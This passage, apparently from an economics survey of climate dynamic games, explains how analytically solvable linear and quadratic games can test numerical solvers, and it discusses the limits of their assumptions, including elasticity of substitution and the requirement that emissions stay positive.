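Programmers can use these games to test their solvers. In the linear games, the open-loop and feedback equilibria coincide, so iterated best response and time-backward iteration should return the same emissions, and any difference is numerical error. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* provides a harder test, with twelve unequal regions that react to each other. Its model can also include a tipping event. If the chance of the event is constant, the value functions before tipping are also quadratic, so a programmer can check the solver on that case before letting the chance rise with temperature.

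The formulas also show the direction of an effect and why it occurs, which a table of simulated taxes often cannot. In the sulfur game, they give the exact condition under which one region's geoengineering leads another to raise its carbon tax.

The assumptions that allow a solution by formula can strongly affect the results. Logarithmic welfare fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1, and in DIRESCU moving that number between 0.69 and 1.5 changed the carbon taxes more than threefold. Linear games leave out the reaction of emissions to the carbon stock, which is what makes feedback policy differ from open-loop policy. The quadratic solution for twelve regions holds only while every region's emissions stay above zero. This condition is easily met in a model where full cooperation cuts emissions by a few per cent. But in the growth-damage model of Cai, Brock and Xepapadeas, the cooperating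 North eliminates all its emissions in the first year, so a formula of this kind would fail immediately.
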